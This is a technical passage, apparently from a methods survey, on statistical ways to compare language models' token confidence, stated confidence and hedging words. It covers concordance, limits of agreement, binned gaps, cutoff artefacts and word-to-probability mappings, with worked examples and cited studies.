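Zhang and colleagues used at most 200 questions for five of their eight classification tasks, so a typical correlation in one of those settings can't be distinguished from zero. Their average over many settings is much more precise. A simple way to get an interval for this average is to resample the questions with replacement within each task, recalculate every correlation and average them again. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the average varies. If the conclusion should extend to tasks outside the study, the tasks need resampling as well.

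Reliability has to be measured at the same level as the correlation it corrects, either within one task or across pooled tasks, because reliability depends on how much the questions differ. Suppose the noise in format $b$ of the pooling example has a standard deviation of 0.08. Within one task, where the total variance is 0.01, the reliability is $1 - 0.0064/0.01 = 0.36$. Over both tasks pooled, where the total variance is 0.05, the reliability is 0.87. A researcher who measured reliability only on the pooled questions would conclude that noise hardly matters, although most of the variation within each task is noise.

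## Closeness of the two values

Correlation doesn't measure how far apart two confidences are. Several other measures do, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

### Average differences and limits of agreement

The table returns to the six questions from the first rank-correlation example, with the difference $d_i = b_i - a_i$ for each.

| Question | Token confidence $a$ | Stated confidence $b$ | $d$ |
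|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | -0.05 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 | -0.01 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The mean difference measures the general offset between the formats. It is $0.45/6 = 0.075$, so stated confidence is 7.5 points higher on average. The mean absolute difference ignores the signs and measures the typical distance on one question, which is $0.57/6 = 0.095$. If one format were 0.3 higher on half the questions and 0.3 lower on the rest, the mean difference would be zero and the mean absolute difference would be 0.3.

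Something similar happens in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate how decisive each step sounded, and compared the ratings with how consistently the reasoning model produced the same step again. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, decisiveness averaged 0.717 and consistency 0.682, a difference of only 0.035, but the average absolute gap, computed with a binned measure described below, was about 0.34. Over all the study's examples, decisiveness was higher than consistency in 44.7% of cases and lower in 46.4%, so the gaps largely cancelled.

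Bland and Altman's limits of agreement describe the spread of the differences:

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\, s_d$$

Here $\bar d$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, which is 0.10 in the example. The limits are $0.075 \pm 0.195$, or -0.12 to 0.27. With enough questions, about 95% of the differences should fall between the limits. The method comes from medicine, where 85% of the studies reviewed in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* used it to compare instruments. According to that review, the differences should be roughly normally distributed, and their mean and standard deviation should stay the same across the range of measurement.

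A Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between each question's two values against their average, helps to check this. In an example from *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, two raters' scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but the plot shows that one rater scored higher at the low end and lower at the high end. This pattern is hard to see in an ordinary scatterplot. Confidence scores that cluster near 1 often violate the normality condition, in which case the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the observed differences are safer to use than the formula.

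### Lin's concordance coefficient

Lawrence Lin proposed a coefficient in 1989 that combines correlation and closeness in one number:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 r \sigma_a \sigma_b}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + (\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the Pearson correlation, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the means, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations. The coefficient is 1 only if the two values are equal on every question. *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient* explains that the coefficient equals $r$ multiplied by a factthat measures how far the best-fitting line lies from the line of equal values. That factor is 1 when the formats have the same mean and the same standard deviation, and less than 1 otherwise. For the six questions, $r$ is 0.93 and Lin's coefficient is 0.82.

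The two can be much further apart. Suppose stated confidence has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.05, token confidence has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation is 0.9. Then

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.20}{0.05^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.32^2} = \frac{0.018}{0.1449} = 0.12$$

The formats rank the questions almost identically, but their values agree poorly, mostly because of the offset. Subtracting 0.32 from every stated confidence would raise the coefficient to $0.018/0.0425 = 0.42$. If the stated values were then stretched to a standard deviation of 0.20, it would rise to 0.9.

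The variance of the differences is $0.05^2 + 0.20^2 - 0.018 = 0.0245$, so $s_d = 0.157$ and the limits of agreement are 0.01 and 0.63. These limits need care because the gap varies greatly between questions. If the relationship is linear, stated confidence rises by only $0.9 \times 0.05/0.20 = 0.225$ for each unit of token confidence. At a token confidence of 0.40 the expected stated value is 0.875, a gap of 0.475, while at 0.80 it is 0.965, a gap of 0.165. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* notes that unequal variances always produce such a trend in a Bland–Altman plot, and recommends checking the variances first. Models whose stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale will often show this trend.

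Lin's coefficient is relative to the spread of the scores, so it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between the two values. *A novel graphical evaluation of agreement* simulates two datasets that both have a coefficient of 0.85, but one has limits of agreement about twice as wide as the other's. Similarly, if two confidence formats have equal means and correlate at 0.85, the coefficient is 0.85 whether both standard deviations are 0.05 or both are 0.20, but the limits are about ±0.05 in the first case and about ±0.21 in the second. Only the first pair would be close enough for most uses.

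### Closeness expected by chance

The two values can be close simply because both formats use the same narrow range. Suppose each format gives 0.90 on a random half of the questions and 0.95 on the other half, independently of the other format and of whether the answer is right. The two values never differ by more than 0.05, and the mean absolute difference is 0.025. Yet the correlation between them is zero, and each format has an AUROC of 0.5, which means its values don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

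To see how much closeness the two distributions would produce by themselves, a researcher can pair every value of one format with every value of the other, regardless of question, and average the differences. The corrected score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{observed average difference}}{\text{average difference over all pairings}}$$

The score is 1 when the values are identical and 0 when the formats are no closer than under random pairing. In the crowded example, both averages are 0.025, so the score is 0. For the six questions, the 36 pairings of a token confidence with a stated one have a mean absolute difference of 0.227, so the score is $1 - 0.095/0.227 = 0.58$.

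With squared differences in place of absolute ones, the score is Lin's coefficient, and *imply*, a paper on cell-type analysis, also defines it this way. The earlier 0.12 means that the mean squared difference, $0.0245 + 0.32^2 = 0.1269$, was only 12% below the 0.1449 expected from random pairing. The absolute and squared versions can differ considerably for the same data (0.58 and 0.82 for the six questions), so a report should name the one it uses.

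The two values can be close even when the corrected score is near zero. If an application only needs values within 0.05 of each other, the crowded formats meet that requirement. The correction shows that this closeness is not evidence of a shared signal.

Crowding also helps to explain a result from Liu and Cohan (2026). In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, they calculated the average sampling agreement behind each hedging phrase a model used, then tested how well that average predicted agreement on new questions from the same dataset. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest error of the 13 models, 0.08 on average, but also the least consistent ranking of phrases across datasets, with a mean rank correlation of 0.32. GPT-5-Nano had nearly twice the error, 0.15, and a rank correlation of 0.90. Gemini's averages for different phrases varied by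 only about 8% of their mean, compared with 27% for GPT-5-Nano. When the averages are this close together, agreement is easier to predict but the phrases are harder to rank consistently.

### Gaps within bins

Another way to limit the effect of crowding is to sort the questions into bins by one format, average the absolute gap within each bin, and give every bin the same weight. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced this method to compare the decisiveness of an answer's wording with sampling agreement. The paper reports 1 minus the average gap, so higher scores mean closer agreement.

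The plain average would have been misleading in the study. Under an ordinary prompt the models never hedged, so decisiveness was about 1 for every answer, and 1 minus the average gap equaled the average sampling agreement. That average reached about 0.8 on PopQA for the most confident model. With ten equally weighted bins from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.54 on the same questions.

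Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a strategy that ignores confidence, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) repeats this when it puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7. This baseline is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because its decisiveness of 1 differs from its confidence by 0.5 on average, but it is too low for other strategies that ignore confidence. Decisiveness drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 has an average gap of 1/3 and scores 0.67, and a constant decisiveness of 0.5 has an average gap of 0.25 and scores 0.75. A score of 0.7 is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than a baseline of 0.5 suggests.

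Equal-width bins also penalize a model that uses only part of the scale. Gani and colleagues point out that a model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 leaves the lower bins empty and loses points for them, even if its wording matches its confidence perfectly. Their version puts the same number of examples in each bin and weights each bin by its width, so it covers only the range the model uses.

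The order of averaging also matters. If a bin holds two questions, each with a token confidence of 0.7, and their stated confidences are 0.5 and 0.9, the average absolute gap is 0.2, but the gap between average token confidence and average stated confidence is zero. ECE uses the second kind of gap, but between average confidence and accuracy.

### The reliability audit on MMLU-Pro

Large offsets between stated and token confidence occur in practice. In a May 2026 audit, Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam test with ten options per question, using several prompts. They measured token confidence as the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all valid letters. For stated confidence, they asked the model in a follow-up request for a probability between 0 and 1 that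 its answer was right. The first two columns of the table are averages over the prompts that gave enough readable numbers, and the third is the first minus the second.

| Model | Stated minus accuracy | Stated minus token | Token minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
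| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence. A small gap between the two formats is weak evidence that either is close to accuracy. Gemma had the smallest gap but was the most overconfident, because its token confidence was also far above its accuracy. Llama had the largest gap, but its token confidence matched its accuracy on average.

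When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead, stated confidence was still higher than both accuracy and token confidence for every model. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy changed by less than 0.10 for four models. For Llama it fell from 0.60 to 0.32, but that figure is less reliable because Llama gave enough readable percentages on only one prompt.

The result depends on the task. On the four easier tests, stated confidence usually had an ECE similar to or lower than that of token confidence. Grimbly's two formats likewise had different ECEs in the African languages and equal ones in English. However, two formats can have equal ECEs but give different values. If accuracy is 0.5 and one format always gives 0.7 while the other always gives 0.3, both have an ECE of 0.2, but their values differ by 0.4 on every question.

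### How a cutoff can create a pattern

Researchers sometimes replace the two values with the labels "high" and "low" and count the disagreements. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the stated confidences and then applied a cutoff of 0.5. Of 831 questions, 90 had low stated confidence and high sampling agreement, which they call excessive hedging, and 9 had the reverse, which they call performative certainty. A follow-up run gave 86 and 9. The mean difference between stated confidence and sampling agreement was only -0.006, and the median was -0.0004, so stated confidence was not much lower on average despite the lopsided counts.

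The ratio of hedging to performative certainty came mostly from the position of the cutoff. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so performative certainty was impossible. All 9 cases of performative certainty came from the remaining combination, and all 90 cases of hedging came from two combinations.

An invented example shows how moving the cutoff can reverse the pattern.

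| Question | Stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Cutoff 0.50 | Cutoff 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.55 | hedging | both high |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 | both low | false certainty |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.52 | hedging | both high |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.40 | both low | false certainty |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | both low | false certainty |

Both formats average 0.45. A cutoff of 0.50 gives two cases of hedging and none of false certainty, while a cutoff of 0.41 gives three cases of false certainty and none of hedging.

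The number of hedging cases minus the number of false-certainty cases equals the number of questions with sampling agreement above the cutoff minus the number with stated confidence above it. For Ghosh and colleagues, this difference is $90 - 9 = 81$ questions. If each format had its own cutoff at its median, the hedging and false-certainty counts would be equal by construction, apart from ties.

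The labels also produced apparent patterns in the questions. Pooled over models and tasks, the type of disagreement was associated with features such as digits or several named entities. No feature was significant within any single combination of model and task, and none predicted the size of the difference. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns of the same problem with medical measurements, where splitting values at a cutoff discards information and the results can vary with the cutoff. A cutoff makes sense when software will act on it, but it describes the difference between two continuous scores poorly.

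The tiny mean difference isn't strong evidence of agreement either, because a format's average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than its ECE. On the 842 questions with all signals in the follow-up, ECE was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for sampling agreement, so their averages had to be within 0.107 of each other. The standard deviation of the differences, 0.114, is more informative. It gives limits of agreement of about -0.23 and 0.22, a wide range for stated values that mostly stay below 0.5.

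### When values are comparable

Subtracting one confidence from another assumes that both are on the same scale. A stated 80% is meant to be the probability that the answer is right, while sampling agreement and token confidence measure how likely the model is to produce that answer. These can differ even in a model that reports its confidence perfectly. If a model always gives the same wrong answer but states 30% confidence, its sampling agreement is 100%, and the gap of 0.7 reflects useful information about correctness that sampling agreement doesn't capture.

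"Token confidence" can refer to several quantities. Kim and Kang list single-token probability, the likelihood of the whole sequence, a length-normalised likelihood and inverse perplexity. If a two-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the first token's probability is 0.90, the sequence likelihood is 0.36, and the geometric mean, which equals inverse perplexity, is 0.60. A stated confidence of 0.60 would then be lower than the first token's probability, higher than the sequence likelihood and equal to the inverse perplexity.

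The choice between raw and normalized confidence matters even for one-letter answers. Suppose a model gives the letter C a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10 in total, and opening words such as "The" the remaining 0.60. The raw confidence in C is 0.30, but dividing by the total for the letters raises it to $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. Using one rule throughout to identify the model's answer, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the ECE of token confidence by 0.114 on average across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The median change was only 0.017, so a minority of combinations with very large changes raised the average.

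Other scores aren't probabilities. One measure that Gani and colleagues use, DeepConf, averages the negative logarithms of the five most probable next tokens' probabilities. This average has no upper limit, so they divide it by 8, which they chose based on the range they observed, and cap the result at 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the next four have 0.0025 each, the average is 4.8 and the rescaled score is 0.60. Five tokens at 0.2 each give 0.20. A score of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right. Dividing by 10 instead of 8 would lower every score below the cap by a fifth, which would change how far those scores are from decisiveness but not their order.

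The entropy of a model's sampled answers has the same problem. If ten samples split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 1 bit. The maximum for ten samples is 3.32 bits, so one natural rescaling gives a confidence of $1 - 1/3.32 = 0.70$, while sampling agreement is 0.50. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) avoids comparing such ranges by testing only whether lower uncertainty goes with better answers on average.

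Rank correlation is the better measure of agreement between formats when their scores have no common scale. Alternatively, each format's scores can be mapped to estimates of the probability of being right, using a mapping fitted on separate graded questions, and the estimates can then be compared. Their mean difference will usually be close to zero because both mappings are fitted to the same accuracy, so the comparison should use the spread of the differences and how much smaller they are than if the scores were paired at random.

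## Converting confidence words into probabilities

Researchers must convert a confidence word to a number before they can subtract it from a token confidence or use it to calculate ECE. They can choose that number in at least six ways, and the choice can affect which format looks more confident.

Ten invented answers show the effect. The model attached one of three words to each answer, and a researcher also read the token confidences.

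| Word | Token confidence of each answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| certain | 0.97, 0.90, 0.64 | 2 of 3 |
| likely | 0.94, 0.80, 0.70, 0.58, 0.38 | 3 of 5 |
| possible | 0.50, 0.30 | 1 of 2 |

The five "likely" answers have a mean token confidence of $3.40/5 = 0.68$. The next table compares this mean with the value each mapping gives to "likely". The human values are real, but the model's own translation is invented.

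| Mapping | Data it needs | Value of "likely" | Word minus tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of one human survey | a published table | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| Average of several human studies | a published table | 0.655 | -0.025 |
| The model's own translation | one extra prompt | 0.75 | +0.07 |
| Accuracy when the model uses the word | graded answers | 0.60 | -0.08 |
| Mean token confidence when the model uses the word | token confidences of the same answers | 0.68 | 0 |
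| Matching by percentile | an order for the words, and token confidences | 0.64 | -0.04 |
| A range | a published table | 0.55 to 0.70 | -0.13 to +0.02 |

Two of these mappings give "likely" a higher probability than the token probability, three give it a lower one, and one gives it the same. With the range, the difference could go in either direction. The model's answers are the same in every row, so the differences come from the mappings.

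### Values from human surveys

The easiest source of values is a survey that asks people what probability a word stands for. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) uses the median replies of 123 people as the values of 19 expressions. The median for "likely" in that survey is 70%, and the middle half of the replies run from 65% to 75%.

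Using a table of the probabilities people assign to confidence words assumes that the model uses those words as people do. Such a table is reasonable for estimating what a reader will take from an answer, but poor for inferring the model's own confidence.

Tables of human ratings also differ from one another. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. "Likely" has a value of 0.655, based on 2,227 ratings. Some of the studies collected probabilities, some collected ranges and one collected ratings from 1 to 7. "Quite probable" (0.60) is below "probable" (0.682) in the combined table, and "absolutely certain" (0.92) is below "certain" (0.962), probably because different people rated them on different scales. Every rank correlation computed with the unadjusted table includes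 these reversals.

Many studies replace the table with a judge model that scores how decisive a sentence sounds. Liu and Cohan checked one such judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash, against the survey of 123 people. Over 110 sentences per expression, its mean score was 0.71 for "likely" and 0.90 for "highly likely", compared with human medians of 0.70 and 0.90. The largest difference was for "probably not", where the judge's mean was 0.33 and the human median was 0.25. On 800 longer texts, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.66 with the average human rating of decisiveness, though this was the highest of the eight judges tested. A judge model is therefore a good substitute for the table when a sentence contains a standard hedge, but a weaker one for free text.

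### Asking the model what a word means

A researcher can also ask the model what probability a confidence word stands for, but early language models had little grasp of these words. Sileo and Moens gave models a description of a scene and a conclusion whose probability people had rated, then had them choose which of two confidence words fit. GPT-2 chose correctly 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while two human annotators averaged 89.5%.

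Current models do much better. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 and several small open models. The prompt asked for the probability that an event described by the expression would happen, and defined 0, 50 and 100. For each expression, each model gave ten answers with only a number and ten with a number and a short explanation.

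On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and gave almost exactly the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other words higher numbers than the human benchmark, which combines 20 older studies. This difference seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, by 2.1 points on average, but the result was only borderline significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

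The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about this word, with some giving it a value near zero and others near 50. The difference also depends on the human benchmark. It shrinks from 14 points to 5 against the table by Duan and colleagues, which lists "possible" at 46.

The values of opposite terms don't add up to 100 in either group. "Likely" and "unlikely" sum to 85 for people and about 96 for the models. Calculating "unlikely" as 100 minus "likely" would therefore give a value too high by human standards. With the values from Duan and colleagues, the subtraction gives 34.5, but people put "unlikely" at 19.8.

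Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its replies more consistent, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes assigned "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%, because it misread the scale. In some runs, GPT-oss-20b assigned "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Since a single reply can be unreliable, a researcher should ask several times and check how much the replies vary.

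Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's translations work in both directions. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word, and then asked in a separate request what number the word stood for. The table shows the average difference between the original number and the model's answer for some of the models.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
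| GPT-5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4-8B | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

A model that always returned 50 would have an average error of 25, so the models in the last two rows did worse than a constant answer. Some error is unavoidable when a model uses only a few values, because it can't return every number. With $k$ evenly spaced values, each one covers a stretch of $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its length, or $25/k$. GPT-5.5 used 15 values, which accounts for 1.7 of its 4.5 points of error. For the best models, translation alone can produce a gap of 0.05 between a stated number and a translated word.

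These tests measure the probability a model assigns to a word on its own. A model may assign 75% to "likely" and still use the word mostly with answers that are right half the time. Context can also affect the assigned probability. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belém and colleagues, who found that models assign the same expression a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they rate as true. Converting a word in the context of its answer therefore mixes the word's meaning with the model's own estimate of whether the answer is correct.

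Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993), in *Comparing the Calibration and Coherence of Numerical and Verbal Probability Judgments*, proposed a stricter design for research on people, in which each person first chooses a small vocabulary, places its words on a scale, and then uses only those words. They compared this method with ordinary numerical judgments under three payoff conditions. A researcher could adapt the design for a model by fixing its list of words, asking it in separate requests to translate them into probabilities, and only then asking for its confidence in its answers. The comparison would then not depend on how other people interpret the words.

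### Accuracy when the model uses a word

The value of a word can also come from the answers it accompanies. If $n_w$ answers carry the word $w$, its value is the share of them that are right:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} y_i$$

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "fairly certain", which GPT-4o used on 31 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o answered 20 of them correctly, so the phrase converts to a probability of $20/31 = 0.645$. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.81. The study kept words and phrases that a model had used at least ten times, and with ten answers the interval extends about 0.3 on each side of the estimate.

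This mapping makes the words calibrated by construction. Each word's value equals its accuracy on the answers that supplied the values, so on those answers an ECE with one bin per word is exactly zero, even if the model chose its words badly. In the ten-answer example, the gap of -0.08 for "likely" is the accuracy of those answers minus their token confidence. It therefore measures the tokens' overconfidence, and would be the same if the model had used an unrelated word in place of "likely".

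The mapping also orders the words by accuracy, which gives the highest AUROC possible for those words on the same answers. If two words have the same underlying accuracy, one will still look more accurate by chance, and the mapping will rank it higher. Both ECE and AUROC must therefore be computed on a second set of answers.

Liu and colleagues derived the values for confidence words from the training questions of seven datasets and tested them on other questions, for seven models including GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The average ECE was 0.082 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.177 on questions from other datasets. When the models stated their confidence as numbers, it was 0.166.

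Within a dataset, confidence words have an advantage over stated numbers in this comparison, because the words' values were fitted to that dataset's answers and the numbers were not adjusted. Even so, on new questions from the same dataset, GPT-4o's numbers had a lower ECE (0.076) than its words (0.086). Across datasets, the words did worse than the numbers for six of the seven models.

### When a mapping changes the order

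Rank correlation and AUROC don't change if a mapping $f$ keeps the words in order. If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(a_i) > f(a_j)$ exactly when $a_i > a_j$, and $f(a_i) = f(a_j)$ exactly when $a_i = a_j$. Both metrics depend on the confidences only through these comparisons.

A mapping that gives two words the same value creates ties, and one that swaps them reverses every comparison between them. Suppose a model uses two words on 100 answers:

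| Word | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | 30 | 20 |
| likely | 40 | 10 |

A human table gives "very likely" a higher value than "likely". Of the $70 \times 30 = 2{,}100$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer, $30 \times 10 = 300$ have "very likely" on the right answer and "likely" on the wrong one, and $30 \times 20 + 40 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(300 + 500)/2{,}100 = 0.38$, which is worse than guessing. It rises to 0.50 if both words get the same value and to 0.62 if "likely" gets the higher one.

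Duan and colleagues report a real case of this kind. They gave seven models a list of uncertainty phrases to work into their answers, then used their human table to assign each answer a confidence score. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, AUROC was 0.41. When they fitted new values for the phrases to the correctness labels, AUROC rose to about 0.6. Reversing the human order would have given $1 - 0.41 = 0.59$, so for this model and task the human table was informative but tended to rank incorrect answers above correct ones.

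Their fitting method extends the accuracy mapping to answers with several phrases. The confidence of an answer, $c$, is the average of the values of its phrases, and the method looks for the values that minimise

$$-\sum_i \bigl[\,y_i \log c_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - c_i)\,\bigr]$$

If each answer had only one phrase, and $k$ of the $n$ answers with a given phrase were right, the minimum would be at $k/n$, the observed accuracy. A second term in the method pulls similar phrases toward the same value to steady the estimates for rare ones. It measures similarity by shared three-character sequences. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so the term would pull their values together despite their opposite meanings, although its weight is small.

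The table compares some of the fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the human ones.

| Phrase | Human | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| confident | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| can | 0.570 | 0.355 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

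Fitting gives some phrases the same value ("can" and "very likely") and reverses the order of others ("I think" now ranks above "almost certain"). Both changes affect AUROC and any rank correlation with another format.

All eleven fitted values that Duan and colleagues list are multiples of 1/31 to within rounding (0.355 is 11/31, and 0.839 is 26/31). This suggests that they are positions on a relative scale, from 0 for the lowest phrase to 1 for the highest, rather than probabilities of being right. The zero for "likely" doesn't mean that GPT-4o was wrong whenever it used the word. Such values can improve AUROC, but subtracting them from token confidences would be meaningless.

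The prompt may also have contributed to the low position of "likely". A model required to include an uncertainty phrase will use one even when it is certain, so the results may not apply to words it uses without that requirement. But values fitted to one model worked fairly well for others, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on SciQ, so the pattern is not specific to GPT-4o.

The two-line proof requires the same mapping for all answers. Fitting a separate mapping for each dataset can preserve the order of the words within every dataset but change the order in the pooled data. As with Ghosh and colleagues' separate calibrations, this can raise a pooled correlation even if the model chooses its words no better.

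### The other format's average or percentile

To compare words with token confidence or sampling agreement, a researcher can take each word's value from that other format:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{n_w} \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} b_i$$

This needs no correctness labels, but it makes the mean difference between the formats zero for every word, so that difference can't show whether the words are too strong or too weak. We can still measure how much of the variation in the other format the words account for. In the ten-answer example, the squared distances of the token confidences from their overall mean add up to 0.492. The squared distances of the three word averages from that mean, counted once per answer, add up to 0.230, so the words account for $0.230/0.492 = 47\%$ of the variation.

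Part of that figure is due to chance. If someone shuffled the words among $n$ answers at random, $k$ different words would still account for $(k-1)/(n-1)$ of the variation on average, which is $2/9 = 22\%$ here. With 100 answers it would be 2%. Evaluating a model that uses dozens of rare phrases therefore requires many answers, or a second set on which to test the averages.

Percentile matching uses less information about the pairing of the formats. The researcher puts the words in order, sorts the token confidences separately, and gives each word the average of its slice. In the example, "certain" gets the mean of the three highest token confidences, "likely" the mean of the next five and "possible" the mean of the last two:

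$$v(\text{likely}) = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 + 0.64 + 0.58 + 0.50}{5} = 0.64$$

Two of these five values belong to answers with other words, so the result differs from 0.68, the average for the "likely" answers. Over all ten answers, the two formats have the same mean, 0.671. Percentile matching therefore removes any overall difference in level between the formats, so a model whose words are all far too strong is indistinguishable from one whose words are well chosen.

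The value of a word also depends on how often the model uses the other words. Without the two "possible" answers, "likely" would be matched to the five lowest of the remaining eight token confidences and its value would drop to 0.62, even though the "likely" answers are unchanged. The method is useful for finding individual answers on which the two formats disagree after differences in overall level are removed. If only the order matters, a rank correlation gives the same kind of information and doesn't require invented values.

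### A range or distribution for each word

All the mappings so far give a word one value. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) instead described a word by a membership function, which scores every probability from 0 to 1 on how well the word fits it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely). Two experiments estimated these functions from people's paired comparisons. *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) compared an indirect method based on paired comparisons with direct ratings, because a word's apparent vagueness might depend on how it is measured.

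Suppose the membership function for "likely" rises from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at 0.6, stays at 1 up to 0.8 and falls back to 0 at 0.9. The five token confidences in the example, 0.94, 0.80, 0.70, 0.58 and 0.38, then have memberships of 0, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. Their average, 0.56, measures how well the word fits the token confidences. It doesn't distinguish confidences that are too high for the word from ones that are too low, so the researcher has to check that separately.

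A simpler method is to give each phrase a range of probabilities. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used a meta-analysis of human studies to set the ranges for "likely" (0.55 to 0.70), "quite likely" (0.70 to 0.80) and "very likely" (0.80 to 0.90). Two of the five token confidences fall within the range for "likely", two are above it and one is below.

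Converting a confidence word into a range instead of a single probability makes the formats look closer. If the distance is zero for answers inside the range and is measured from the nearest edge for answers outside it, the average distance in the example is $(0.24 + 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.17)/5 = 0.10$. The average is 0.17 if distances are measured from the range's midpoint, 0.625. A range from 0 to 1 would make the distance zero for any model, so a report should give the width of its ranges along with the distance.

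Later work on calibration treats words as full probability distributions. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) does so because one person may use a phrase such as "High Confidence" for anything from 80% to 100%, and different people understand the same phrase differently. Words can't be rescaled like numbers, so the paper's method learns a rule for replacing some phrases with others, such as "likely" with "possible", sometimes at random in fixed proportions. The paper applies this method to radiologists as well as to models.

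### The same word on eleven datasets

Even converting a word into a range of probabilities works only if the word means much the same from one task to the next. Liu and Cohan tested whether this holds for 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on 11 datasets covering factual questions, science exams, common misconceptions and reading comprehension. The system prompt asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. A second model extracted the hedges and merged variants such as "possible" and "possibly". Each hedge's value was its average sampling agreement, based on 20 further answers to each question. Sentences without a hedge were a separate category.

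The values were steadier within a dataset than across datasets. When the averages and the test answers came from different parts of the same dataset, the typical error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models, with a mean of 0.12. When they came from different datasets, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29, with a mean of 0.20.

The table shows how far the values moved for some of Qwen3-32B's hedges.

| Word | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
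|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
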